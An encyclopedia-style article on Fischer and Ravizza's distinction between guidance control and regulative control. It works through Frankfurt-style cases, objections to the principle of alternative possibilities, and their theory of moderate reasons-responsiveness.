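# Guidance control and regulative control in theories of responsible agency

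## What is the difference between guiding an action and being able to do otherwise?

In the philosophy of free will, guidance control and regulative control are two kinds of control that people can have over their own conduct. The American philosopher John Martin Fischer named them, and he and Mark Ravizza built a theory of moral responsibility on the distinction. Roughly, a person has guidance control when they steer an action themselves, and regulative control when they could also have steered it differently. The two nearly always go together in ordinary life, so a slightly odd case is needed to show the difference.

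The usual example is a driving-school car with two sets of controls. The driver, Sally, wants to turn right, so she signals, turns the wheel and takes the car carefully round the corner. The instructor beside her does nothing. But Sally doesn't know that if she had begun to turn any other way, the instructor would have used the second set of controls to make the car go right.

Sally controls the turn to the right. It happened because she meant it to, and she steered the car just as she would have without an instructor beside her. But she could not have made the car go anywhere else. Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, tells the story with himself at the wheel and compares it with a drive in an ordinary car, where the driver could have gone left by deciding to. He points out that he guides the car in exactly the same way on both drives. In another version there is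 no instructor, but a hidden fault in the steering would have sent the car right whichever way he turned the wheel. For his purposes, it makes no difference whether a person or a mechanical fault rules out the other routes.

Guidance control is the control a person has when an action comes from their own decision process and that process is suitably responsive to reasons. Regulative control includes the power both to do the action and to do something else instead. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) marks the difference with the preposition "over". Sally controls the car and is in control of it, but she does not have control *over* it, because "over" implies that more than one path is open to her. Everyday English does not consistently follow this distinction, so the preposition is best taken as a label.

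Guiding a car is more than causing it to move. If Sally had sneezed and jerked the wheel, she would have caused the car to go right, but she would not have guided it there. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) gives sneezes, seizures and involuntary spasms as examples of causing without guiding. They lack the link to reasons that guidance requires. Much of Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns how strong that link must be and what makes a decision process a person's own.

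In an interview with Richard Marshall, Fischer describes regulative control as a two-way power: the person does one thing, could have done another, and would have been acting freely either way. This amounts to having guidance control on both paths, so the mere possibility of a different result is not enough. If the car could have gone left only because Sally's arm went into spasm, that possibility gives her no regulative control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates the difference between what is possible and what is in someone's power with a skydiver who has jumped from her plane. Her floating in mid-air involves no contradiction, but she is not able to do it.

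Fischer compares his car case to a much older one from John Locke, in which a man stays in a room for his own reasons, not knowing that the door is locked. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily, though he could not have left. Fischer concedes that this man still has some options, since he could have decided to leave and tried the door. The driver of the car with the faulty steering could likewise have decided to go left and turned the wheel. Because both people have some alternatives, these cases support only the narrower point that a person can guide an outcome without being able to bring about a different one. In his 1969 argument, Harry Frankfurt tries to remove the remaining options too, by adding an intervener who stands ready to act on the person's brain at the first inclination to choose differently.

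### Why responsibility seems to need alternatives

The distinction matters to philosophers mainly because of moral responsibility. To be morally responsible for an action is to be open to praise or blame for it. Fischer follows P. F. Strawson in treating responsible people as fitting targets of attitudes such as gratitude, resentment, indignation and respect. Someone who rescues a child is as responsible in this sense as someone who robs a bank. Responsibility requires more than control. A man who takes a colleague's lunch, reasonably believing it is his own, controls his action, but his ignorance excuses him.

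The traditional view of the control that responsibility requires is the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), under which a person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. PAP is attractive partly because people who want to escape blame say that they had no choice or couldn't help it, and others often let them off if this is true. If a bully forced the man to steal the lunch, or a neurological disorder compelled him to, blame seems out of place. Another argument for PAP is that it is unfair to blame someone for what they could not avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who already doubts PAP, because the dispute is about whether blame is fair in such cases.

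The everyday excuses are better evidence, but people who cannot do otherwise have usually lost something else as well. Brainwashing, for example, takes away a victim's alternatives but also damages the victim's capacity to weigh reasons, and perhaps the damage is what excuses them. We cannot tell from ordinary cases which loss excuses the person, because the two usually occur together.

Sally guides her car even though she cannot make it go anywhere else. Suppose she turns right to flatten a neighbour's fence. Her reasoning is as good as ever, and the instructor has not influenced it. Most people will probably still blame her. If they are right, the loss of alternatives may not be what excused the victim of brainwashing either. The example gives a reason to look more closely at what the excuses have in common, but it does not refute PAP, since a defender can point out that Sally was still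 free to decide against the turn.

### From determinism to the denial of responsibility

PAP became important largely because of what follows from it if determinism is true. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, so that at any moment only one future is possible. Compatibilists hold that people could have free will and be morally responsible for their actions even in a world like that. Incompatibilists deny it. (An incompatibilist need not think that determinism is true. Libertarians, in the sense the word has in this debate, are incompatibilists who believe that at least some people do have free will.)

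The route from determinism to the denial of responsibility has these steps:

1. If determinism is true, the state of the world in the remote past and the laws of nature together entail everything that anyone does.
2. In such a world, a person who did one thing could have done another only if they were able to break a law of nature or to make the remote past different from what it was.
3. Nobody is able to do either.
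4. So, if determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise than they did.
5. A person is morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise (PAP).
6. So, if determinism is true, nobody is morally responsible for anything they did.

Steps 1 to 4 follow a version of the Consequence Argument that Cyr sets out in *Is Semicompatibilism Unstable?* These steps concern only the freedom to do otherwise. PAP connects that freedom to praise and blame.

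For a long time compatibilists accepted PAP and attacked step 4. Their classical reply, which goes back to David Hume, analyses "she could have done otherwise" as "if she had wanted to do otherwise, she would have." This conditional can be true in a deterministic world, because it concerns what would have followed from a different want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) explains why the analysis fails, using the example of Danielle, whose father offers her a choice of two puppies, one black and one blond. Unknown to either of them, she is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. She happily picks up the black one. If she had wanted the blond puppy, she would have picked it up, but she was not able to pick it up. Some compatibilists still reject step 4, but they need a better account of ability.

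### Semicompatibilism

Fischer does not dispute step 4, but he denies step 5. He calls his position semicompatibilism, the view that moral responsibility is compatible with determinism whether or not the freedom to do otherwise is. On this view, guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires. If determinism took away everyone's regulative control, people would be in something like Sally's position, but they could still be responsible for their actions.

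Semicompatibilism takes no stand on whether determinism rules out the freedom to do otherwise. Timpe (2009), in *Demotivating Semi-Compatibilism*, calls it "officially agnostic". Fischer himself is less neutral. Hieronymi (2011) reports that Fischer suspects regulative control and determinism are incompatible, and in Philosophy Talk's *Did I Cheat?* he writes that he does not think the two can be reconciled. A semicompatibilist could disagree with him about that and keep the rest of the theory.

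Part of the appeal of basing responsibility on guidance control is that people could still be responsible if determinism turned out to be true. Fischer thinks it would be strange if people's standing as responsible agents depended on whether physicists ended up with laws that hold with 100 per cent probability or with 99 per cent. If he learned tomorrow that it was 100, he says, he would feel no inclination to stop regarding himself and others as responsible. He considers this a desirable feature of a theory, but not evidence that the theory is true.

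Denying PAP also does not establish compatibilism, because it removes only one argument from determinism to the denial of responsibility, and there may be others. Source incompatibilists argue that responsible people must be the ultimate sources of their actions, and that nobody is in a deterministic world, because conditions sufficient for every action were in place before the person was born. This argument does not depend on whether the person had alternatives. Sally's case does not answer it, because the instructor contributes nothing to her turn, whereas the remote past, if determinism is true, guarantees it. One could consistently blame Sally for the fence while believing that determinism, if true, would excuse everybody. Fischer accepted from early on that this worry needs a separate reply. He has examined the reasons philosophers give for thinking that determinism directly rules out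 responsibility and found none of them good, though source incompatibilists dispute this.

Semicompatibilists must also explain, as Cyr points out, why a victim of extreme coercion or manipulation is not responsible when an ordinary person in a deterministic world is, given that neither may be able to do otherwise. The account of guidance control is meant to explain this difference. An ordinary person's action comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons, and one of those conditions should fail in cases where a person is excused.

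### Override without determinism

The story of the dual-control car does not depend on determinism. Even if the laws of nature involved chance, Sally would still be unable to take the car left while the instructor sat there. The question of what she controls arises whenever one party could override another but does not. Philosophers usually call the party who could override a "counterfactual intervener"; a plainer name is "idle intervener".

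Fischer quotes an everyday example of such an intervener from Keith Wyma, who remembers learning to ride a bicycle at the age of four. His father ran alongside with his arms around the boy, touching him lightly but not holding him up, and would have tightened his grip at the first wobble. The boy rode straight down the street, but afterwards he was not sure whether to be proud, because he could not have fallen. As an adult, Wyma thinks the ride was his own because he could still have faltered badly enough for his father to have to steady him. Fischer is not persuaded that this kind of leeway is what makes a person responsible. He thinks responsibility depends on how the action actually came about, and the father played no part in keeping the bicycle up.

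If determinism rules out alternatives, it does so for everyone at all times, whereas an intervener rules out particular options for a particular person, perhaps only temporarily. The intervener is also a second agent, whose power we can examine separately. If Sally had started to turn left and the instructor had taken over, the car would have taken the same path around the corner, but the turn would have been the instructor's doing.

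So on Fischer's view, a person can be responsible for an act without having power over the outcome. Sally is responsible for turning the car right, even though she had no power over which way it went. But power over outcomes sometimes matters. In another of Fischer's cases, a man called John sees a child struggling in the sea, believes he could easily save it, and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, the child would have drowned even if he had jumped in at once. John may well be responsible for deciding not to help and for not trying, but Fischer thinks he is not responsible for failing to save the child.

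Neither Sally nor John could have changed the outcome, so that inability alone cannot explain why only John escapes responsibility for it. Fischer's explanation depends on whether the outcome was sensitive to how the person moved their body, ignoring interventions that never took place. If we ignore the instructor's possible intervention, Sally's car would have gone left had she turned the wheel left. In John's case there is no intervention to ignore, and nothing he could have done would have reached the child in time.

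## Does responsibility require alternatives when an intervener stands by?

Sally, in the dual-control car, could still have decided not to turn, so a stricter test of PAP needs someone who could not even have decided otherwise. Frankfurt (1969) tried to construct such a case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*.

Frankfurt starts with coercion, because he suspects that the principle of alternate possibilities (PAP) gets some of its plausibility from the fact that coercion excuses people. A threat usually removes the victim's alternatives and is also the reason the victim acts. To separate these two effects, Frankfurt imagines that Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones is so stubborn that no threat could change his mind, he is fully responsible, but the threat hasn't removed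 his alternatives. If the threat frightens him so badly that he forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he is not responsible for the act. Frankfurt is most interested in a Jones who would have given in to the threat, as any reasonable person would, but who acts on the decision he had already made. He thinks the threat does not affect this man's responsibility.

This is still not a clear counterexample to PAP, since Jones could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a more thorough intervener called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If it becomes clear that Jones is going to decide on something else, Black will make him decide on the action and perform it. Frankfurt leaves the method open. Black might use hypnosis, a potion or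 direct manipulation of the brain, and readers can pick whatever method they think would take away Jones's ability to do otherwise. But Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Philosophers now call a case of this kind a Frankfurt-style case. The argument that Frankfurt draws from it goes roughly as follows:

1. Jones decided and acted for his own reasons, and Black did not influence him.
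2. Because of Black, Jones could not have decided or acted otherwise.
3. If Black had not been there, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.
4. If a fact makes no difference to what someone did or why they did it, it has no bearing on their responsibility.
5. So Jones is as responsible as he would have been without Black.
6. Without Black, he would have been responsible.
7. So Jones is responsible although he could not have done otherwise, and PAP is false.

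Most critics attack the second step and argue that Jones had an alternative after all. David Widerker accepts that he had none and rejects the fourth step, asking what Jones should have done instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his argument with Trent, who coughs loudly during a lecture because a bug has flown into his mouth. If the lecturer is annoyed, Trent can ask what she would have had him do, and without a good answer it seems wrong to blame him. Jones could ask the same question. But the bug made Trent cough, whereas Black contributed nothing to what Jones did, and Frankfurt thinks this is the difference that matters. Widerker's question also does not support PAP for praiseworthy actions, since nobody thinks a rescuer should have done something else.

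### Acting only because there was no alternative

If PAP is false, we need some other explanation of why "I couldn't have done otherwise" so often works as an excuse. Frankfurt thinks we accept it because we take the speaker to be telling us why they acted. Jones could truthfully say that he had no alternative, but offering this as an excuse would be disingenuous, because it isn't why he acted.

Frankfurt proposes that a person is not responsible for what they did if they did it *only* because they could not have done otherwise. Someone who acted because they really wanted to can then be responsible, even if the circumstances that left them no alternative also helped to produce the action. He rejects a version without "only", which would excuse anyone who acted because they could not have done otherwise. That version would serve an incompatibilist about as well as the principle of alternative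 possibilities (PAP) does, because if determinism is true and rules out alternatives, the causes that lead a person to act also prevent them from acting differently. But he thinks it misreads the excuse "I had to do it". When we accept that excuse, we take the speaker to mean that they acted only because they had to, and not because they really wanted to.

Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, illustrates the role of "only" in Frankfurt's principle with two drug addicts who are both content to be addicted. One takes the drug only because he believes that the craving would overwhelm him if he tried to abstain. The other takes it because he wants it, and may not know that he could not resist. On Frankfurt's principle, only the first has an excuse. Don Locke had objected that a contented slave is still a slave, and that neither addict is responsible. Fischer replies on Frankfurt's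 behalf that the second addict may take the drug for the same reason as a nonaddict who simply likes it, in which case his action reveals the same thing about him as the nonaddict's action would about the nonaddict.

It is harder to agree about this addict than about Jones, because the addict's irresistible desire moves him, whereas Black never intervenes. Frankfurt later described a user whose dormant addiction would have driven him to take the drug if he had not chosen to. He did choose to, so the addiction played no part in his taking it. This is a Frankfurt-style case without a second agent. A machine could also take Black's place.

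### Flickers of freedom

Philosophers discuss Fischer's version most. Black is now a neurosurgeon who, while removing a tumour from Jones's brain, secretly installs a device that lets a computer monitor and control him. If Jones shows an inclination to decide to vote for Jimmy Carter, the computer will make him decide to vote for Ronald Reagan, and he will do so. Jones decides on his own to vote for Reagan, so the computer only monitors him.

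Even here, Jones seems to have an alternative. The computer stays idle because it detects no inclination towards Carter, and Jones could have had that inclination. Fischer later called small alternatives like this "flickers of freedom". But if the prior sign is something like a blush or a pattern of brain activity, it is a poor basis for responsibility, because Jones does not produce it on purpose. Margery Bedford Naylor, whose version of the reply the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as representative, looks for the alternative in the vote itself. Jones could not have avoided voting for Reagan, but he could have avoided voting for Reagan *on his own*, and perhaps this is what he is responsible for.

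Peter van Inwagen reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing particular events from general facts. He holds that an event with different causes would have been a different event. If the computer had caused Jones to vote for Reagan, that would have been a different act of voting, so Jones could have prevented the act that actually took place. Jones could not have prevented the fact that he votes for Reagan in one way or another, but van Inwagen denies that Jones is responsible for that fact. If we held Jones responsible for the fact that he either votes for Reagan on his own or is made to by the computer, van Inwagen sees no reason not to hold him responsible also for the fact that he either votes for Reagan on his own or two plus two equals four.

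Fischer doubts the theory of events behind this argument. Suppose the Emperor of Japan began the attack on Pearl Harbor with the words "Commence the attack". It seems odd to say that there would have been a different attack if he had used other words. Fischer's more important objection is that, even if van Inwagen is right about events and something different would have happened, Jones would have had no control over it. If the computer had taken over, his choice would not have come from his practical reasoning, and he might not have been acting at all.

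In the terms that Fischer and others later used, the alternative is not *robust*, meaning it is not significant enough to help explain why Jones is responsible. This seems right about the blush, because if Jones cannot control whether he blushes, the fact that he might have blushed gives him no extra control.

Some defenders of PAP reply that an alternative need not be robust to matter. Even a tiny one may show that nothing determined Jones to act as he did, and perhaps that is part of why he is responsible. But on this view the alternative is only evidence that his action had the right sort of causal history. This leaves room for an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, but it largely gives up the idea that people are responsible because of what else they could have done.

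### The prior-sign dilemma

Fischer's story doesn't specify how reliably the inclination indicates what Jones will decide. Robert Kane, Carl Ginet and Widerker each argue that the case fails however one fills in this detail. Suppose that Jones always blushes shortly before deciding to vote for Reagan, and that the computer would intervene if he did not blush. He blushes, the computer does nothing, and he decides to vote for Reagan.

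The blush either guarantees Jones's decision or it doesn't. If it does, whether by causing the decision or by sharing a cause with it, then something that happened before Jones decided settled what he would decide. Incompatibilists will not agree that he is responsible for such a decision, so the case begs the question against them. If the blush does not guarantee the decision, Jones could have blushed and still decided to vote for Carter, and the computer would not have stopped him. He may well be responsible, but he also had a robust alternative.

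Frankfurt anticipated part of the problem. He suggests that Jones's face might always twitch before he chooses one option and never before he chooses the other. Any plausible view of decisions, he says, allows for causal relations between a decision and what leads up to it, and the twitch itself may be undetermined. So the case is possible even if determinism is false, but this doesn't answer the dilemma. If the twitch determines the decision, it makes little difference to an incompatibilist that the twitch happened by chance.

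Supposing that Jones could control the twitch doesn't help the case against PAP either. Defenders of PAP allow that people can be responsible because of alternatives they had earlier. For example, they blame a man who gets drunk and then cannot stop himself from hitting someone, because he could have stayed sober. They could likewise trace Jones's responsibility to the twitch, when he still had an alternative.

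The dilemma has limited force, because a compatibilist who accepts PAP has no reason to object to a sign that determines the decision. But PAP matters in this debate largely as a premise in the argument for incompatibilism, and incompatibilists are the people a defender of Frankfurt-style cases most needs to persuade.

Fischer has a reply even if the sign determines the decision. He asks incompatibilists to grant only that if Jones is not responsible, this isn't because of Black, who had no effect on him. Black's readiness to intervene makes Jones unable to do otherwise, so that inability cannot in itself excuse a person. But an incompatibilist can answer that the sign had already left Jones with only one possible decision before Black had anything to do. The sign, unlike Black, is part of the actual sequence or reflects something that is. So it is not obvious that Fischer has separated the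 lack of alternatives from the determinism that incompatibilists object to. Most defenders of Frankfurt have instead tried to find a case in which nothing determines the decision and the person still has no robust alternative.

### Doing without the sign

Mele and Robb (1998), in *Rescuing Frankfurt-style cases*, present a case without a prior sign. Bob is deliberating about whether to steal Anne's car, and nothing determines how his deliberation will end. Earlier, without Bob's knowledge, Black started a second, deterministic process in Bob's brain. At a certain moment, it will cause Bob to decide to steal the car unless he makes that decision on his own at the same moment. Bob does so, and his own deliberation pre-empts Black's process, which causes nothing. If his deliberation had been heading for any other decision, Black's process would have disabled the parts of his brain needed for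 that decision and produced the decision to steal.

Black starts his process whatever Bob is going to do, so Black needs no advance information about Bob's decision. Neither half of the dilemma seems to apply. Bob's decision comes from undetermined deliberation, but he could not have failed to decide as he did.

Widerker and Carlos Moya doubt that the two processes can interact in this way. Black's process must still be running at the moment of decision, or it could not guarantee the result. But if it is running and deterministic, they do not see what stops it from causing the decision. Mele and Robb answer that Bob is constituted so that the undetermined process takes precedence when the two coincide. The critics doubt that even a thought experiment can coherently stipulate this.

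One might also doubt that Bob's deliberation is undetermined, given that Black's process has removed every other possible result. Derk Pereboom, who rejects PAP, compares an atom that can swerve at random as it falls with an atom falling through a tube too narrow for it to swerve. He thinks one could reasonably argue that the second atom's fall is determined, even though contact with the tube never changes its course.

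Moya also argues that Bob's way of deciding is not sensitive to reasons. Even if Bob had learned that the car contains a device that kills almost anyone who tries to steal it, he would still have decided to steal it, because Black's process rules out every other decision. Moya's conclusion follows only if Black's process counts as part of Bob's way of deciding, and Fischer and Ravizza would exclude anything that was ready to intervene but did not.

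David Hunt's blockage cases are simpler, but they face the same worry about determinism. In these cases, something has blocked every neural pathway in Jones's brain except the one his thoughts will follow anyway, so he never runs into a blockage. Critics see little difference between closing off every other outcome and determining the one that remains. Alvarez (2009), in *Actions, thought-experiments and the 'Principle of alternate possibilities'*, asks instead why the activity in the open pathway could not just stop. If it could, Jones might have refrained from the action without using a blocked pathway.

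### Tax Evasion and what makes an alternative robust

Pereboom keeps the intervener and the trigger, but changes what the intervener looks for. In his case Tax Evasion, Joe is considering whether to claim a tax deduction he isn't entitled to. He knows that claiming it is illegal, that he probably won't get caught, and that if he were caught he could plausibly plead ignorance. Joe is selfish, but doesn't always ignore everyone else's interests. He could decide against claiming the deduction only if a moral reason struck him with a certain force. Nothing determines whether such a reason will occur to him, and if one did, he could still decide either way.

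Unknown to Joe, a neuroscientist has implanted a device that would detect a moral reason of this force and immediately make him decide to cheat. No such reason occurs to him. He decides to claim the deduction, and the device stays idle.

The device is triggered if Joe considers a strong moral reason to be honest. He must do this before he can decide to be honest, so the device does not have to predict his decision. Even if no such reason has occurred to him so far, that does not guarantee that he will cheat, because one could still occur to him at any moment before he decides. But he cannot decide to be honest, because considering the reason would trigger the device first. Pereboom concludes that Joe is responsible for a decision that nothing determined and to which he had no robust alternative.

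Joe does have some kind of alternative, especially in later versions of Tax Evasion, where he can choose to pay more attention to moral reasons. The argument therefore depends on whether this alternative is robust. On Pereboom's view, a robust alternative must be something the person could have done voluntarily and that would have made them blameless for the kind of act in question. The person must also have had some awareness of both facts, so that their responsibility doesn't depend on a lucky escape they knew nothing about. Pereboom revised this criterion after suggestions from Dana Nelkin, Jonathan Vance and Kevin Timpe, and refined Tax Evasion in response to Moya and Widerker.

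Pereboom decides whether an alternative would have made someone blameless by imagining the case without the device. Joe could then have thought hard about the moral reasons and cheated anyway, so thinking about them would not have cleared him. Moya thinks that whether an alternative is significant depends on the circumstances, and that a Frankfurt-style case is an extreme circumstance. With the device in place, attending to the moral reasons is the most Joe can do towards being honest. If he had done so and the device had then taken over, it would be hard to blame him for the result. Both judgements seem reasonable. Pereboom's is about whether attending to moral reasons is normally enough to avoid blame, and Moya's is about whether it would have been enough for Joe.

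Kittle (2018), in *When is an alternative possibility robust?*, objects that Pereboom's criterion is too demanding even where there is no intervener. He imagines that Pete has to choose a meal for a charity dinner and knows only one of the options, butternut squash. Pete could look up the full menu first, but he orders the squash by email without looking. Kittle thinks Pete had a robust alternative because he could have looked at the menu and knew that this would keep his options open, even though he might still have ordered the squash. On this account, an alternative can be robust if the person would not have incurred further blame by taking it and believed that it would keep their options open.

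Kittle applies this to one of Pereboom's later cases, in which Jones has two minutes to vote for or against a tax cut. Jones thinks voting for it would be slightly wrong. He could vote against it only after vividly imagining that his boss would find out and refuse to promote him, but a device would force him to vote for the cut if he imagined this. Without the device, he could imagine it and still vote either way. Pereboom says Jones has no robust alternative to deciding to vote for the cut, but Kittle says he does, because he could have imagined the punishment to keep his options open.

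Hunt and Seth Shabo side with Pereboom. Suppose a smoker can quit only by completing a twelve-step programme, and a friend would secretly give him a pill that makes his craving irresistible if he joined. They agree that joining is a robust alternative to continuing to smoke, because it would be a first step towards quitting. Imagining the punishment would not be a step towards voting against the tax cut, since Jones would still have the whole decision to make. They add that if there were no device, and Jones imagined the punishment but still voted for the cut, he would be no less to blame than if he had voted for it straight away. They do not strictly require that a robust alternative reduce blame in such a case, and Kittle points out that they could not. A person who decides not to do something, then changes their mind and does it, is usually just as blameworthy, even though deciding not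 to do it was surely a robust alternative.

Kittle's criterion also needs a restriction. Pete could have delayed his choice by scratching his head, but this would be a robust alternative only if he could have done it to keep his options open. A more basic problem arises in a Frankfurt-style version of the dinner case, where an intervener would make Pete order the squash even if he looked at the menu. If he looked, he would wrongly think he was keeping his options open. The alternative's robustness therefore depends partly on Pete's view of his situation, which a defender of Frankfurt could count as part of Pete's actual reasoning.

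### Would Jones be acting at all?

The dilemma concerns how Black knows when to intervene. Alvarez questions whether Black could succeed even if he did know. A Frankfurt-style case works only if Black could make Jones perform an action that Jones cannot avoid performing. Alvarez argues that this is inconsistent with what it is to act.

If an earthquake shook Jim's limbs in exactly the pattern of a samba, Jim would not have danced. If someone pressed another person's finger against a trigger, the one who pressed would have fired the shot. Similarly, Black could make Jones's body move without making Jones act. Frankfurt's Black is supposed to avoid this problem by causing Jones to *decide* to act. But Alvarez sees no reason to call what Black would produce in Jones's brain a decision, because it would not come from Jones's reasoning or his response to his situation. Even an exact copy of the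 brain activity that normally accompanies his decisions would not be a decision, just as Jim's samba movements would not be a dance.

Black could use threats or bribes instead. These do lead people to act, but Alvarez thinks they work by persuasion, which leaves the person able to refuse, though perhaps with terrible consequences. She says much the same about compulsions and "irresistible" desires, which people often resist. So if Jones acts, he could have refrained, which means Black cannot force him to perform an action.

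If determinism is true and rules out the ability to refrain, Alvarez's objection implies that nobody ever acts. A person who makes a cup of tea would be no more an agent than Jim in the earthquake. Some philosophers accept this, but many would rather give up the view of action that leads to it. One could avoid the result by denying that determinism removes the ability to refrain. Alvarez says she takes no side on whether determinism and responsibility are compatible.

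Fischer can accept much of what Alvarez says about the forced vote. In 1982 he had already doubted that Jones would be acting if the computer took over, and he used this to argue that Jones's alternative does not give him control. Alvarez instead concludes that if Jones would not have been acting, he could have avoided the action he performed. They disagree about what PAP requires. Alvarez thinks it is enough that Jones could have refrained and that this was up to him, and she denies that refraining requires a separate decision not to act. Fischer wants an alternative in which Jones himself chooses and acts on his own reasoning.

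To avoid the problem of forced actions, Fischer later described an intervener who would instantly kill the agent if he were about to decide otherwise, which leaves the agent no other action available. Alvarez answers that the agent could still have not done what he did, and that whether he did it depended on his decision. Most people would probably hesitate to describe dropping dead as refraining from something. If killed, the agent would not have performed the action, but it is much less clear that not performing it was in his control.

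### An unsettled dispute

Philosophers still disagree about whether any Frankfurt-style case succeeds. In 2020 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy found little consensus on PAP, and debate over Pereboom's Tax Evasion case has continued. Patarroyo's *On Contextual Alternatives* (2023) argues against Moya's claim that the extreme circumstances of these cases turn slight alternatives into robust ones. If Patarroyo is right, Tax Evasion survives one of the main objections, though Pereboom still has to defend his account of robustness against critics such as Kittle.

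PAP is hard to refute partly because a counterexample must remove every relevant alternative, and critics can usually find one that remains. Stoody (2015), in *Defending Frankfurt*, therefore targets a different principle, that people are responsible partly *because* they could have done otherwise. He thinks blockage cases refute this principle. PAP could still be true, since responsible people might always happen to have alternatives, but Stoody thinks we would have very little reason to believe it.

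Fischer and Ravizza's theory could rest on that weaker conclusion. If Jones's remaining alternatives do not help explain why he is responsible, something in the actual sequence must explain it. The cases do not show what that is. Frankfurt's description of Jones as acting "for reasons of his own" suggests that the explanation involves his reasons. But a compulsive hand-washer may also have reasons for washing, so we still need to know how Jones's way of deciding differs from the hand-washer's.

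## What makes a person's decision process responsive to reasons?

The hand-washer and Jones both act for reasons, but they differ in what they would do if the reasons changed. If the hand-washer learned that the tap water was contaminated, he would probably go on washing. If Jones had learned something damning about Reagan before he voted, he might well have chosen Carter. Intuitively, people control what they do when a good enough reason would have led them to do something else.

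Jones fails this test too. Because Black's computer is monitoring him, he would have voted for Reagan whatever he learned about the candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with Frank Zappa, who is playing the banjo. Left alone, Zappa would gladly switch to the guitar if Jimi Hendrix walked into the studio and asked him to. But Jerry Garcia, in the role of a benevolent demon, wants to hear the banjo and will manipulate Zappa if he shows any sign of stopping. So Zappa would keep playing the banjo even if Hendrix asked for the guitar. If we go by what he would do, Zappa seems no more responsive to reasons than the hand-washer, although Garcia does nothing and Zappa is playing because he wants to.

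Fischer and Ravizza think people like Jones and Zappa have guidance control, so they can't define it in terms of what the person would do if the reasons were different.

### From the person to the mechanism

Their solution is to ask how the *mechanism* would respond. By this they mean the process that in fact produces the action, which need not be anything mechanical. Ordinary deliberation is a mechanism in their sense. The test goes roughly as follows:

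1. Find the process that actually led to the action. Garcia contributed nothing to Zappa's playing, so he is not part of it.
2. Imagine other situations in which the same kind of process operates and nobody interferes with it.
3. Vary the reasons in those situations and see whether the person acts differently.

If Hendrix asks for the guitar while Garcia is away, Zappa puts down the banjo. The process behind his playing is therefore responsive to at least this reason, even while Garcia is watching.

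Leaving Garcia out may look like a trick to get the desired result, but we test other dispositions in the same way. A sugar lump is soluble even if someone is ready to seal it in plastic before it can get wet. To find out whether it is soluble, we ask what would happen if water reached it. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, likewise compares Frankfurt-style cases with odd cases about properties such as solubility. He stresses that the imagined situations are not options open to the person. They only help to describe what the actual process was like, so the test does not give Zappa regulative control. (Carolina Sartorio, another compatibilist, thinks that the actual causes of an action are rich enough to do this work without any appeal to mechanisms.)

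### How responsive is responsive enough?

Almost any decision process would respond to some reason, but hardly any to every good one. Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three degrees of responsiveness. In each definition, a "sufficient reason" is one good enough to justify doing something else.

- A mechanism is *strongly* responsive if, were it to operate when there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the person would recognise the reason and act on it.
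- It is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it operates, there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, and the person does otherwise for that reason.
- It is *moderately* responsive if it is regularly receptive to reasons, including some moral ones, and at least weakly reactive to them.

Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, reject strong responsiveness as a requirement because nobody who knowingly does wrong would meet it. Such a person has recognised a sufficient reason to do otherwise and failed to act on it. Weak responsiveness, which they had used in an earlier version of the theory, requires too little. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, had already criticised it on these grounds and suggested restricting the reasons that count.

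The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of a dancer called Matilda shows what is wrong with weak responsiveness. Matilda is enjoying her waltz too much to stop for $100, but she needs money and would stop for $1,000, which is enough to make her mechanism weakly responsive. But suppose that she would not stop for $1,001, or for any other sum except exactly $1,000. Her behaviour would no longer make sense, and it would be strange to cite her response to that one sum as proof that she is in control. If she would stop for $1,000 or more, and for other incentives of similar weight, her responses form a pattern that we can understand.

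Matilda doesn't have to respond to every good reason. Suppose she hears that her mother has had a serious accident and needs her help. She admits that she ought to go, but keeps dancing because she is enjoying herself. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, she was *receptive* to the reason, since she recognised it, but not *reactive* to it, since she didn't act on it. We would still want to blame her, and their theory allows this as long as she is sensitive to a sane and stable range of other reasons.

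*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008) sets out the two conditions in more detail. A mechanism is regularly receptive if there is an understandable pattern of possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise. It is weakly reactive if, in at least one of these situations, the person chooses to do otherwise and does so for that reason.

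Fischer and Ravizza illustrate receptivity with someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. This person would recognise that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. To decide whether such a pattern is understandable, Fischer and Ravizza imagine interviewing the buyer afterwards. If the buyer could give no explanation that made sense of the pattern, we should not hold them responsible for buying the ticket.

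Only the person's *recognition* of reasons has to follow a pattern. Imagine a Matilda who sees that $1,001 is as good a reason to stop as $1,000, but who would stop only for exactly $1,000. By the letter of the definition, she could be moderately responsive, because she recognises reasons in a sensible way and would act on one of them in one situation. If this seems too lenient, the problem is that the theory requires so little reactivity.

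Fischer and Ravizza require so little reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any of them. They do not make this claim about receptivity. Someone could easily understand the force of money but not of promises, whereas the ability to act on a recognised reason looks more like a single capacity, which people may have and fail to use. Requiring regular reactivity might also excuse people who consistently ignored what they knew to be right, because of that very consistency.

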